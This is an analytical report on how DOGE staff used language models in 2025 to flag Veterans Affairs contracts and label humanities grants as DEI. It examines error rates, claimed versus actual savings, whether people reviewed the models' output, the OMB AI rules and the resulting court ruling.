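If the staff were right, all 760 were false positives. But staff had to decide whether a grant promoted DEI, while the model was used to classify whether it related to DEI at all. A history of a massacre can easily relate to DEI without promoting it. Some of the disagreement must come from this difference in wording, and the published figures do not show how much.

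Fox used the model only on grants marked N/A, so there is no way to tell whether it would have agreed with staff on the clearest cases or how many of those it would have missed.

Michael McDonald, then the agency's acting chairman, later went through some of the rationales under oath. He said they often made no sense to him, and he did not think the grants he was shown should have ended for the reasons given. He had similarly written to Fox on 1 April 2025 that the projects marked N/A were "harmless when it comes to promoting DEI". His criticism is more credible than the same criticism from a grant recipient because his agency was defending the terminations in court. However, it covers only a few grants, which the plaintiffs' lawyers had picked.

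Fox could have measured the effect of his wording in an afternoon by asking the model three questions about each of 100 descriptions: whether it related at all to DEI, whether its main purpose was to promote DEI, and whether it was unrelated to DEI. Asking the first question twice would have shown how many answers changed by chance. If a grant's label changes whenever the question does, the label mostly reflects the question, and a person needs to read the grant.

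### How a good tool can produce a bad list

Even with a clear definition and an accurate model, most of the flags can be wrong if few contracts meet that definition. Suppose that 1 percent of Veterans Affairs' 76,000 contracts are wasteful, and that a tool catches 90 percent of those and wrongly flags only 2 percent of the rest. All these figures except the number of contracts are invented.

| | Wasteful | Not wasteful | Total |
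|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 684 | 1,505 | 2,189 |
| Not flagged | 76 | 73,735 | 73,811 |
| Total | 760 | 75,240 | 76,000 |

The tool classifies 98 percent of all contracts correctly, but only 684 of its 2,189 flags, or 31 percent, are correct. Most flags are wrong because the tool mistakenly flags about 2 percent of the more than 75,000 sound contracts, and only 760 contracts are wasteful.

The share of flags that are right depends heavily on how much waste there is. If 5 percent of contracts were wasteful, 70 percent of the same tool's flags would be right. If waste stayed at 1 percent but the tool wrongly flagged only 0.5 percent of the sound contracts, about 65 percent would be right. Lavingia thought he had found little waste at the department. If he was right, his script was working in the conditions where false alarms make up the largest share of flags.

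A list that is 31 percent right can still help reviewers find wasteful contracts. Nearly one in three of the flagged contracts would be wasteful, compared with one in a hundred picked at random. But cancelling every contract on the list would do serious harm, because the department would end more than two sound contracts for every wasteful one.

Experts could also have checked the real list quickly. By examining a random 300 of the roughly 2,190 flagged contracts, they could have estimated the share of correct flags to within about five percentage points. At an hour per contract, this would take eight people about a week. Estimating how many wasteful contracts went unflagged would take much more work. In the example, only about one unflagged contract in a thousand is wasteful, so a sample of 300 would probably contain none.

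### Corrections and reversals

Reversals are a rough minimum count of mistakes, since an agency that restores a contract is usually admitting that it should have kept it. The clearest case at Veterans Affairs is Secretary Collins's February list of up to 875 contracts, which the department drew up before Lavingia arrived. After another week of review, officials had removed about 300 contracts from the list and cut their savings estimate by more than $1 billion, Military Times reported in *After review, VA scales back plans for contract cancellations* (2025).

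The department withdrew about a third of its selections within days. According to a letter from members of Congress, published by the Senate Committee on Veterans’ Affairs (2025), the selections had included contracts for suicide prevention, radiology and cancer care, along with more than a dozen that helped the department detect waste and fraud. In a reply to one of the senators, Collins wrote that the department had restored services after hearing from its own specialists in fields such as radiation safety.

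No AI tool is known to have played any part in this very bad list, which people apparently made in a hurry. A fair judgment of the script would compare its selections with the poor ones officials were making without it.

Leases offer another comparison, and nobody has reported that AI chose those either. On 30 March 2025, DOGE listed 679 government leases for termination. GAO found that by October DOGE had removed 415 of them, or 61 percent, from the list because the agencies no longer planned to leave. In at least one case, the building's owner would not agree to withdraw the termination, and the government had to negotiate a new lease that cost over $1.5 million more per year.

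No comparable figure exists for the AI tools. Veterans Affairs has not said how many of the script's flags its staff rejected. DOGE spared about 40 humanities grants, but these don't count as corrections, because its rules for exceptions gave the grant agency's leaders no procedure for reporting a wrong label.

### Flagged and cancelled contracts at Veterans Affairs

Another way to judge the script is to compare what it flagged with what the department cancelled, but the available counts come from different people and are hard to reconcile.

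| Date in 2025 | Count | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 March | 585 | Cancellations announced by the department |
| From 18 March | Over 2,000 | Contracts flagged by Lavingia's script |
| 16 May | 447 | Contracts the department told Congress it had "terminated and closed" |
| June | Nearly 600 | Cancellations according to department officials |
| June | 655 | Cancellations found by Senate committee Democrats |
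| June | At least 24 | Contracts on the script's list that ProPublica confirmed as cancelled |

These figures show that the department did not simply follow the script's list. Even if all 655 cancelled contracts had been on it, about two-thirds of the flagged contracts would still have been running in June. Some may have ended later, because the department was still reviewing its contracts.

The two dozen matches are a minimum that reporters assembled by hand, so they don't show that the script had no influence. According to GIJN, the reporters looked up contracts on public contracting websites, confirmed the cancellations and tried to speak to people who knew the work. Public records were incomplete, and some contracts that the department said it had ended did not appear as cancelled in the federal procurement database. The reporters also had results from early runs of the script, and Lavingia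 may have delivered a different list.

The overlap also does not prove that the flags influenced cancellations, because some overlap would occur by chance. If someone flagged 2,000 of the 76,000 contracts at random and the department independently cancelled 600, about 16 would be on both lists, not far below the 24 confirmed matches. This comparison is crude, since the number of contracts Lavingia processed is not public and the true overlap may be much larger than 24. But the confirmed matches alone are too few to show that a flag made cancellation more likely.

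Most of the cancelled contracts may have come from a review that predates the script. That review covered nearly 2,000 contracts for professional services and led to the 585 cancellations of 3 March. Officials' June figure of nearly 600 and the Democrats' 655 are not much higher. Many of the 585 cancellations took months to complete. The list of 447 from May included at least 80 contracts that had ended under President Biden, so the department had closed at most 367 of them since January. A contract could therefore have been selected in February, flagged by the script, and ended in May without the flag making any difference.

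An investigator would need to know when officials chose each contract and what reasons they recorded to settle the matter. Comparing flagged contracts with similar unflagged ones that were still undecided on 18 March would also help. If, for example, officials cancelled 20 percent of the flagged contracts and 5 percent of the unflagged ones, the script probably influenced their decisions. The department has not published the information needed for this analysis. ProPublica reported that in June 2025 senators were still complaining that the department had not given Congress a complete and accurate list of the contracts it had cancelled.

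The fact that a flagged contract was later ended does not show that the flag was right. ProPublica found that the contracts both flagged and ended included one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device that researchers use to develop better cancer treatments, and another for analysing blood samples for a research project. Officials may have had good reasons to end them, but ending them isn't evidence of waste.

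### Claimed and actual savings

Cuts that removed a lot of waste should have saved a lot of money. GAO examined the claimed savings in two audits, published in August and September 2026. It did not assess any AI tool or separate the contracts a model had flagged from the rest, so its findings concern the cuts and the accounting behind them.

Most of the gap between claims and results comes from how DOGE defined savings. Its stated formula started with a contract's ceiling, the most that the government could ever spend on it, including optional extensions, and subtracted what the government had already committed. Suppose a contract has a ceiling of $10 million and the government has committed $2 million. The contractor has earned $1.5 million of that when the government terminates the contract. DOGE's formula counts $8 million as savings, although the government might never have spent that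 money. The termination frees at most $500,000 of committed money, minus any settlement with the contractor.

For its August audit, GAO picked 31 contracts from the Defense Department, the Department of Health and Human Services and the US Agency for International Development (USAID), the three agencies with the largest claimed contract savings. It chose the contracts at random within selected groups, and the sample is too small to represent all 13,440 listed contracts. USAID did not respond, so GAO could examine only 21 in detail. DOGE had claimed $7.5 billion in savings on those 21. GAO found that the agencies had freed $77.8 million in committed money, about 1 percent of the claim. The agencies had also lowered some contract ceilings, which may or may not avoid future costs.

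Two contracts account for about three-quarters of the $7.5 billion. DOGE claimed $1.7 billion from one for computer support at more than 700 military medical facilities. Defense officials had explained the work to DOGE, which agreed to leave the contract alone, but the claim stayed on the Wall of Receipts. DOGE also claimed $4 billion from an Air Force contract to modernise computer networks. The Air Force had lowered that contract's ceiling by $3.75 billion without ending the contract, and an official told the auditors that the Air Force could raise the ceiling again if it needed to.

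DOGE also sometimes missed savings. Health officials freed about $50 million from an expiring contract related to COVID-19 testing, for which DOGE had claimed no savings. That seems to be well over half of the freed money GAO found in its sample.

Contracts that agencies had terminated at least in part accounted for only 43 percent of all the contract savings claimed on DOGE's Wall of Receipts. GAO could not verify how DOGE had calculated 96 percent of the $49 billion it claimed in grant savings. DOGE did not respond to GAO.

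The September audit covers Homeland Security, which said its terminations could avoid $10.5 billion in costs. Nearly $10 billion of that was from 30 information technology contracts. These were umbrella agreements, which set terms for ten years and let the department order what it needed. That amount was the most the department could have ordered through 2034. GAO found that the department still needed computers and technical services, and that it committed over $1.7 billion for them in fiscal year 2025 through other government-wide contracts.

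The audit also examined 438 terminated contracts, excluding umbrella agreements. By March 2026, the department had freed $249 million from these contracts but committed another $157 million, partly for settlements and continuing work, leaving a net $92 million. That figure is not directly comparable to the $10.5 billion the department claimed, because the two mostly cover different contracts. Without the 30 technology agreements, the department's claim is about half a billion dollars, and $92 million is a little under a fifth of that.

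The department may have been right to cancel a contract even if doing so saved little. Customs and Border Protection ended a contract for staff who processed migrants at Del Rio, Texas, after the tent-like facilities there closed and apprehensions in the area fell. The decision looks reasonable, but it freed only about $211,000 of the $194 million already committed, presumably because the government had spent most of the money.

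In May, Veterans Affairs gave Congress a list that valued its cancelled contracts at $120.8 billion, although two months earlier it had valued all its contracts at just over $67 billion. The list showed one contract worth about $85 million as $44.8 billion, according to the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs. Lavingia's script had also inflated contract values, but nobody has shown that it caused the errors in the May list.

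### What a stronger model would change

The strongest models of late 2026 can read a whole contract at once and follow long instructions far more reliably than the outdated models used at Veterans Affairs. Giving such a model the full documents would probably have prevented many of the known errors, but it would have done little about errors caused by the instructions.

| Error in 2025 | Would a stronger model with full documents avoid it? | Why |
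|---|---|---|
| Contracts wrongly valued at $34 million | Mostly | It would pick the right figure more often, but an outdated file would still give an outdated value |
| Ceiling-lift maintenance flagged with every field "Not found" | Probably | The full contract describes the lifts as critical safety devices |
| Audits flagged although the prompt said to spare them | Probably | It would follow a specific exception more consistently |
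| A history of the plastics industry labelled DEI | Probably | The connection is too weak even for a broad question |
| Office internet flagged as remote from patient care | Only in part | It would doubt that staff could provide the service, but the prompt still measured distance from the bedside |
| A film about a massacre of Black people labelled DEI | No | The prompt asked about any connection at all |
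| Failure to recognise duplicate contracts | No | The script sent one contract at a time |
| Judging prices without comparisons | No | The prompt supplied no price data |

ProPublica found that in a third of cases, the model flagged a contract because staff could supposedly do the work. Contracts don't record whether a particular hospital has a spare electrician. Even a stronger model would need staffing records to determine that, or an option to answer "unknown".

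Other instructions were incomplete. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, noticed that one passage told the model to "distinguish" between two types of service without specifying which to keep. A capable model would probably guess from the rest of the prompt. In a conversation, the user might have a chance to clarify, but nobody is there to do so when a script runs through thousands of files overnight.

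Better models can also carry out bad instructions more effectively. Lavingia's list of "soft services" to cancel included terms used by cancer registries. Hospital staff warned in internal emails about losing contracts to maintain these registries, and DOGE had marked one such contract "for immediate termination", according to ProPublica. It is unclear whether the script or a person selected that contract. A model that followed the prompt more faithfully would have flagged registry contracts more reliably.

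Longer documents could have a similar effect on DEI flags, which were rare when the model had only the first few pages. Many federal contracts at the time had standard equal opportunity clauses on later pages. If the model had read every page, with the same instruction to cancel anything involving DEI and still no definition of DEI, it might have flagged contracts for cleaning or software because of a clause the government had required.

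## Did people check what the models produced?

Officials in both of the best-documented cases have said that people made the final decisions. This may well be true at the Department of Veterans Affairs, but the department has published nothing showing what its reviewers did with the script's list. At the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), the acting chairman, Michael McDonald, did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on the list he received. DOGE refused his request to spare grants that his staff considered harmless.

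### What a real check requires

Anyone who looks over a list before it goes out has reviewed it in some sense. Whether they could have caught a mistake depends on four things:

1. They know that a model was involved. A reader who thinks a colleague wrote a reason after studying the file will trust it more than one who knows that a model wrote it from a single paragraph.
2. They can consult the underlying documents. A list with a label and a one-line reason rarely contains enough information to show that the label is wrong.
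3. They have time to read those documents, at least for the doubtful cases.
4. They can say no, and the contract or grant then survives.

A reviewer who nearly always agrees may still be checking. Before 2025, NEH's chairs accepted more than 90 percent of the recommendations made by the agency's advisory council, according to testimony by Adam Wolfson, the agency's assistant chair for programs, which McMahon cites. They did so because they trusted the peer review behind the recommendations, in which experts had read the applications. A chair who deferred to ChatGPT's labels would have been relying on a model that had received only a short summary.

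### Review at Veterans Affairs

According to ProPublica, the department's press secretary, Pete Kasperowicz, described "multilevel reviews," and he and Lavingia both said that staff had reviewed everything on the "munchable" list before deciding what to cut.

When the Department of Veterans Affairs announced 585 contract cancellations in early March 2025, it said the career employees responsible for those contracts could stop a cancellation if they felt it would harm veterans' care, benefits or services. These employees were the people most likely to know what a contract was for, so if the department later gave them the same power over the script's list, they could have caught many of its errors.

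Some objections certainly got through, as the contracts restored in February show.

Other employees described a much weaker process. They told ProPublica that when DOGE picked out contracts early in the year, they sometimes had little time to defend them, in one case just a few hours. In an internal email, one employee told a colleague that a contract was on a list for possible termination, and that anyone who found this unacceptable should "go up your chain" with a justification. The sender added that previous requests had allowed only one sentence, of no more than 255 characters, to explain why the contract was essential to the legal purposes of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs the hospitals.

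That is about 40 words, which is enough for some contracts. An employee could have defended the ceiling lifts in under 160 characters with a sentence like this invented one: "This contractor inspects and repairs the ceiling lifts that move patients who cannot move themselves, and the hospitals have no technicians trained to do it." Work that a stranger would not recognise as important is harder to defend. Benjamin Ambrose's job was to fix errors between the department's computer systems that kept veterans from receiving benefits. He told lawmakers in June that nobody was left at the department to do it. To explain why such a contract matters, an employee would have to describe the systems, the errors and their effect on veterans.

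Lavingia's script was flawed, but it gave the model 10,000 characters of each contract, about 40 times what these employees could write to defend one. The email and the accounts of rushed deadlines all predate the script, so they show only how the department treated objections shortly before Lavingia arrived. No comparable account of how staff handled his list has become public, and the department may have improved its procedure after the embarrassment in February.

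The email also describes a weaker power than the March announcement did, because employees could only appeal a cancellation by sending a sentence up the chain, not stop it themselves. Many employees told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decision to end a contract, so someone whose appeal failed would have had no way to tell whether anyone had read it.

It is also unclear whether the reviewers knew that a model had sorted the list. Some may have known, since Lavingia published his code in late March, but others may have assumed that a person had read the contracts at the top and put them there.

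The department was also losing the people who could check the output. In November 2025, its purchasing centres had on average 15 percent fewer contracting officials than a year earlier, according to a GAO study reported by U.S. Medicine. That was well after Lavingia delivered his list, so the figure does not show how many people were available in the spring. But the department's review of all 76,000 of its contracts was still going on in June.

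Scott Amey, general counsel of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, said nobody could be confident the necessary work had been done because the department refused to release details. Secrecy is weak evidence that reviews didn't happen, since agencies also withhold records of work they did properly. An investigator with access to the department's emails could find out whether the reviews took place. In a letter published by the Senate Committee on Veterans' Affairs (2025), lawmakers asked the department's acting inspector general to review the cancellations.

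### McDonald's objections

Much more is known about the humanities endowment, because lawyers questioned the people involved under oath. McDonald testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and did not think it was a suitable way to choose which grants to terminate. According to *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts*, nobody else at the agency knew either.

On 31 March 2025, Justin Fox told McDonald that he needed a plan for the final terminations by the next morning. "We're getting pressure from the top on this," he wrote, and added that he would prefer McDonald to stay on their side. Fox's DOGE colleague Nate Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had not been pressing them, and called the message a "time pressure tactic". He said DOGE generally moved fast so that government employees could not stall.

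Fox also made cancellation the default for grants that staff had marked N/A, meaning no DEI risk. McDonald and Wolfson were to pick out those that seemed not to conflict with the administration's priorities, and DOGE would cancel the rest, so a grant could end because nobody had got round to considering it.

McDonald replied on 1 April that if the "DEI Rationale" on the spreadsheet made clear that a project had no DEI component, DOGE had no justification for cancelling it and should let it continue. This was a sensible test that he could apply without knowing who or what had written the rationales. But he also wrote, "Either way, as you've made clear, it's your decision". Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected the recommendation.

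McDonald and Wolfson saved some grants, within the narrow limits that DOGE set. The American Historical Association (2026), one of the plaintiffs, published part of McDonald's deposition, including a recording of him addressing his staff on 3 April. He told them that he and Wolfson had spent "a couple of days" going over lists with DOGE and making the case for grants. Two eight-hour days would have allowed about 40 seconds for each of the roughly 1,477 grants on the cancellation lists.

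He could not explain several of the results. He did not remember why DOGE had kept a grant concerning the theologian Karl Barth. Another grant that DOGE kept would add 200 entries to an online encyclopedia of Virginia to make its coverage of the Revolutionary era "more inclusive". McDonald said this was "possibly" DEI, but that one would have to know more about the applicant and what the applicant meant by "inclusive". DOGE had not read any of the applications before deciding.

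The haste may have caused mistakes even by DOGE's own standards. McDonald could propose exceptions for only a few subjects, including the American Revolution, but an employee said at the staff meeting that they had heard grants to digitise Revolutionary War newspapers had ended too.

### The termination notices

Fox sent McDonald a draft termination letter at 11:25 p.m. on 1 April. The letter said that an executive order required the endowment to eliminate every activity not mandated by statute. No such order existed, and the one the letter cited did not mention the endowment.

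McDonald missed the claim, although he had worked at the agency for more than 20 years and an order like that would have ended most of what it did. He testified that he had read the letter "not as closely as perhaps I should have", and agreed that he would have objected if he had noticed. He described his input as adding a reference to the federal grant regulations, changing the contact address and removing the line wishing recipients well. The plaintiffs say the false claim went out in the notices.

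DOGE staff typed "/s/ Michael McDonald" at the bottom of the notices. McDonald said he had approved the use of his name, though he could not think of another official document he had signed that way. Fox sent the notices himself, from an email address outside the agency's system that McDonald had never seen. On 3 April he reported that 1,208 of 1,220 notices to organisations had been delivered.

Fox said in his own deposition, also published by the American Historical Association (2026), that each letter was "bespoke" and explained why "Mike and team" had chosen to end the grant. The plaintiffs say all the letters used substantially the same wording. Brett Bobley, the agency's chief information officer, wrote to one group of recipients that DOGE had cancelled their award and that employees like him "didn't realize it was happening".

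### The government's reply

The government argued in court that McDonald made the decision and that DOGE only advised him. McDonald testified that he "was the final decider", and Cavanaugh said that final decisions belonged to agency heads, according to ABC News' *2 DOGE staffers say 'no' regrets for people losing income* (2026). Some evidence supports this. McDonald edited the letter, let DOGE use his name and got some grants off the list. He also testified that he had accepted DOGE's recommendation to skip the usual notification procedure to save time.

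McMahon rejected the argument, mainly because of McDonald's email of 1 April. She called his signature a "fig leaf" and pointed out that he could not explain why some grants were kept and others were cut. Wolfson conceded that the words "it's your decision" were "hard to reconcile" with the claim that McDonald made the final decisions.

Nobody knows whether DOGE would have gone ahead if McDonald had refused to let it use his name. Fox's message of 31 March, which asked him to say if he was "no longer interested", suggests that it would have. Even if McDonald had the final say, he decided without knowing that a model had written many of the reasons.

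### Did Fox check the model's answers?

Fox called ChatGPT's answers an "intermediary step". He also testified that he and Cavanaugh had reviewed every grant with McDonald and Wolfson. McMahon found that neither Fox nor the government had identified any case in which Fox read one of ChatGPT's rationales, disagreed with it and chose not to end the grant.

Fox recalled taking a few veterans' grants out of the DEI group, but he named none of them in the testimony. McMahon describes a grant that should have qualified for removal from the group, for a series of public discussions about Chinese American veterans. ChatGPT labelled it DEI and the government cancelled it. ChatGPT answered "no" when asked whether another programme, in which veterans and people in West Texas would discuss war literature, was DEI.

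Many of the questionable labels that Fox left in place would have been easy to catch, even without a humanities degree. ChatGPT labelled a project to digitise old radio broadcasts of the Boston Pops orchestra as DEI, on the grounds that sharing "valuable cultural heritage" promotes diversity. It gave a whaling museum's plan for a pavilion with a full-size whale skeleton the same label because the museum wanted the pavilion to be "inclusive". It also labelled the restoration of the oldest Dutch colonial building in Albany, New York, as DEI.

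Fox had little reason to correct them, however, since DOGE was cancelling most of the unlabelled grants too.

Here is how the four requirements apply to the people who could have caught the models' mistakes:

| Requirement | Veterans Affairs staff | Fox, checking ChatGPT | McDonald, checking Fox's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knew a model was involved | Not known | Yes | No |
| Could consult the documents | Yes, if they managed the contract | Yes, but he did not read the applications | Yes, but for few grants in the time he had |
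| Had enough time | Sometimes only hours before the script existed; not known afterwards | Yes, apart from a deadline that DOGE set itself | No |
| Could say no | Yes, by the department's account | Yes | Only for a few grants, within DOGE's limits |

At the humanities endowment, the person who could reject a label knew little about the humanities, and people who knew the field had little power. Veterans Affairs might have met all four requirements, but its public statements don't show whether it met the first or the third.

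### Why people accept bad advice

Experiments suggest that a reviewer can meet all four requirements and still miss a model's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, from what they believed was an AI system. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every experience level rated about 80 percent of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated about 20 percent correctly and the most experienced about 46 percent.

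These radiologists knew that the advice came from a machine, had the image in front of them, were free to disagree and were trained for the task. McDonald did not know that the advice came from a machine, and he had little of the other advantages. Reading mammograms is very different from judging grants, so the experiment's percentages don't apply to grants, but it gives little reason to expect that a hurried official would do better.

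Other research found that people were no more likely to follow an algorithm than a human expert. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) describes three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. Participants received a prediction from an algorithm or an equivalent one from a human expert, along with evidence that pointed the other way. In the second experiment, they followed advice from either source more readily when it matched a stereotype about an ethnic group.

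That pattern did not appear in the third experiment, whose participants were civil servants. It took place shortly after a national scandal over child benefits, in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert. If so, reviewers can learn to resist bad advice when they have a recent example of the harm it does.

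People also add more when they know the subject well enough to outperform the model. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. But where people alone outperformed the AI, the combination tended to do better than either.

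This is encouraging for the kind of review that Veterans Affairs described. An engineer who looks after hospital equipment should be much better than an outdated language model at judging a maintenance contract, so could benefit from a rough first sort without being misled by it. Fox knew the administration's priorities but had no experience judging humanities projects, so he had no such advantage over ChatGPT.

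### Where the blame goes

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 such policies and argues that people mostly cannot do the oversight they call for. A promise of human oversight can then make a faulty tool seem acceptable and shift responsibility for its mistakes from the officials who chose it to the employee who was supposed to catch them.

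In 2025, accounts differed over who or what was responsible. Kasperowicz pointed to career experts, and Lavingia to the agency heads. Fox's letters attributed the terminations to McDonald, who told his staff that DOGE had insisted on them. According to McMahon, government lawyers suggested in court that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. She replied that ChatGPT was the government's "chosen instrument".

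Green would require an agency to show that its proposed oversight works before it uses a tool. Veterans Affairs could have tested this with little effort by putting 50 contracts that its experts considered essential in the "munchable" part of the list and counting how many the reviewers saved within their time and character limits.

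## Which rules applied, and what have courts and Congress done?

Federal rules in force in March 2025 told agencies to assess an AI tool's risks before using it for decisions that affected people's rights. They probably covered Fox's use of ChatGPT, but the outcome of the lawsuit over the humanities grants did not depend on them. The plaintiffs won in May 2026 because DOGE had no legal power to end the grants and because the terminations violated the Constitution. Judge McMahon also rejected the government's attempt to blame ChatGPT for the sorting. The case is now before the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York.

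### The budget office's two memos

The rules came from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises agencies on the president's behalf. OMB published the earlier memo, M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 28 March 2024, according to a compliance plan from the health department, HHS (2025). The memo set minimum practices for "safety-impacting" and "rights-impacting" AI. A tool was rights-impacting if its output served as a principal basis for a decision that seriously affected someone's civil rights, such as freedom of speech or protection from discrimination, or their access to important government services.

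Before using such a tool, an agency had to write an impact assessment that stated the tool's purpose and expected benefit, identified the risks and evaluated the quality of the data, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OMB Releases Final Guidance Memo on the Government's Use of AI*. Evaluating the data would have drawn attention to the one-paragraph grant descriptions used for Fox's spreadsheet and the 10,000-character limit in Lavingia's script.

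On 23 January 2025, Trump ordered OMB to revise the memo, according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI* (2025). OMB replaced it on 3 April with memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). Fox and Lavingia both used their models in March, while the older memo still applied. DOGE sent the last humanities termination notices on the day OMB issued the new memo.

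| | M-24-10 | M-25-21 |
|---|---|---|
| In force | 28 March 2024 to 3 April 2025 | From 3 April 2025 |
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" | "High-impact" |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024, with extensions possible | 365 days after the memo, or 3 April 2026 |
| If the agency cannot comply | Stop using the tool, or get a waiver | Stop using the tool, or get a waiver |

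The new memo was meant to speed up the use of AI. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said in the White House (2025) announcement that agencies had fallen behind largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes". Agencies must still test high-impact tools before using them, monitor them and provide human oversight, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*. OMB requires agencies to stop using any such tool if they cannot reduce its risks enough.

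Veterans Affairs was still reviewing contracts in June 2025, after the requirements changed. If its staff were still using Lavingia's list then, the department had until April 2026 to document that it had met the new requirements, and officials could have cancelled every contract on the list before that deadline.

### Did the memos cover these tools?

Neither memo exempts off-the-shelf software. OMB applies the 2025 rules to new and existing AI that an agency develops, uses or acquires, or that someone else uses on its behalf. The rules therefore cover a chatbot that one staff member runs from a spreadsheet.

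It is harder to decide whether a model's output was a "principal basis" for a decision, which is the test both memos used. Akin Gump quotes the phrase from the new definition of high-impact AI. There is a strong case that the output met this test at the humanities endowment. A grant labelled "DEI" could not go on the list of grants to keep, and ChatGPT supplied that label for roughly 760 grants. The government could reply that the model's answers changed few outcomes, because DOGE also cancelled about nine-tenths of the grants without a label. But the model's answer was still the recorded reason for ending those roughly 760 grants, which paid for speech.

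The answer is less clear for Veterans Affairs. The department says its experts reviewed every contract on Lavingia's list, which would mean the flags were an initial screen and not a principal basis for any decision. But some of the contracts plainly concerned safety, including the one for maintaining ceiling lifts.

Under this test, an agency can avoid the safeguards by asserting that people make the real decisions, and nobody then has to check whether those people have the time or information to catch a mistake.

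The 2024 rules would have been harder for OPM to avoid if it had used a model to judge whether employees' jobs were necessary. The rules presumed that a very broad list of employment-related uses affected people's rights, according to Mondaq's *White House Finalizes AI Risk Management Standards for Federal Agencies*. Using a model only to sort employees' acceptances of the resignation offer is less likely to have counted as affecting their rights, since they had already decided to leave.

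Each agency must also publish a yearly inventory of its AI uses, which its chief AI officer maintains. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to report every high-impact use individually. The housing department's inventory leaves out its deregulation tool. It is unclear whether the humanities endowment or Veterans Affairs listed their tools. An inventory depends on staff telling the chief AI officer what they are doing, and at the endowment even the acting chairman did not know that ChatGPT was being used.

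*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler, 2025) describes the memos as "intermediate instruments", which turn broad principles into procedures that agencies can follow. The memos are instructions within the executive branch, and they are a weak check on a team carrying out the president's orders because OMB also works for the president. Someone who loses a grant generally cannot sue an agency for skipping an impact assessment. McMahon cites neither memo in her 143-page opinion.

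### How the use of ChatGPT came to light

Three scholarly associations sued on 1 May 2025, and the Authors Guild and several grant recipients followed on 12 May. McMahon combined the cases two days later. She then issued a preliminary injunction that suspended the terminations and stopped the government from committing the money elsewhere. At that stage she knew nothing about ChatGPT's role and little about DOGE's. She thought the plaintiffs would probably win their free speech claim, but they had not yet persuaded her that DOGE had acted without legal authority.

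In a case like this, the government normally has to give the court the administrative record, meaning everything the decision-makers considered. The government produced 27 documents, all from the humanities endowment. None explained how anyone had chosen the grants or gave reason to suspect that a language model was involved.

On 18 December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete and ordered the government to add to it. She also allowed the plaintiffs to seek evidence from everyone who had taken part in the decisions. The government then handed over about 3,700 more documents, which for the first time described the keyword searches and the use of ChatGPT. McMahon concluded that the government had not searched for documents in good faith and had misrepresented the first set as complete.

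The plaintiffs asked the court to penalise the government for the loss of messages that McDonald, Fox and Cavanaugh had exchanged on Signal, an app that can delete messages automatically. Fox testified that his team used Signal only to coordinate and did its real work over email or on government phones. McMahon criticised the government's record-keeping but refused the request. The loss had not harmed the plaintiffs' case, since they had won without the messages, and they had not proved that anyone deleted the messages to keep them out of court.

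### The dispute over the right court

The government's first defence was that the plaintiffs had sued in the wrong court. Under the Tucker Act, most contract claims against the United States for more than $10,000 belong in the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but has no general power to make an agency reverse a decision. The government argued that a grant is in substance a contract, so a dispute about ending one belongs in that court.

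Two emergency orders from the Supreme Court in 2025 strengthened this argument. In *Department of Education v. California*, the justices suspended a lower court's order requiring the government to keep paying grants. In *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*, they split 4–1–4. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who cast the deciding vote, thought challenges to the grant terminations probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, but that an ordinary federal court could review the policy behind them. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by Justice Brett Kavanaugh, criticised lower courts for not following the Supreme Court's order in the first case.

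McMahon read both orders narrowly. They concerned claims under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies must make decisions, whereas her plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on limits to DOGE's power. Her plaintiffs also asked her to cancel the terminations, not to order payment. Other judges have disagreed about how to distinguish these two kinds of request. In a 2026 decision she cites, the Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, found that a judge had no jurisdiction over claims under that Act because he had ordered the government to restore access to grant money immediately.

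Because of this dispute, McMahon did not decide the plaintiffs' claim that the terminations were "arbitrary and capricious" under the Administrative Procedure Act, though her opinion is scathing about many of ChatGPT's answers. The claim would have tested the use of AI most directly, because a judge would have had to decide whether the agency looked at the relevant facts and gave a satisfactory explanation. That would have included deciding whether a 120-character answer based on a one-paragraph summary was a good enough reason to end a grant.

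### DOGE had no power to end the grants

McMahon found that the terminations were *ultra vires*, meaning beyond an official's legal powers. Congress gave the endowment's chair the power to award humanities grants, and the chair must normally hear from the National Council on the Humanities first. Congress also specified what the chair may do if a recipient fails to carry out a project's purpose, such as counting the failure against future applications. No statute gives DOGE any role in awarding or ending these grants.

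Solicitor General John Sauer had weakened the government's position by telling the Supreme Court in another case that DOGE was a purely advisory body that Congress had not created. He made that argument to keep DOGE's files from being released under the Freedom of Information Act. McMahon reasoned that a body without a statute of its own could not have statutory power to cancel grants. Trump's executive orders could not supply that power either, because a president cannot create authority that Congress has withheld. The orders also left the decisions to agency heads.

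The government cited a regulation that lets an agency end an award if it no longer serves the agency's priorities. But the regulation allows this only "to the extent authorized by law", and it gives the power to the agency, not to DOGE.

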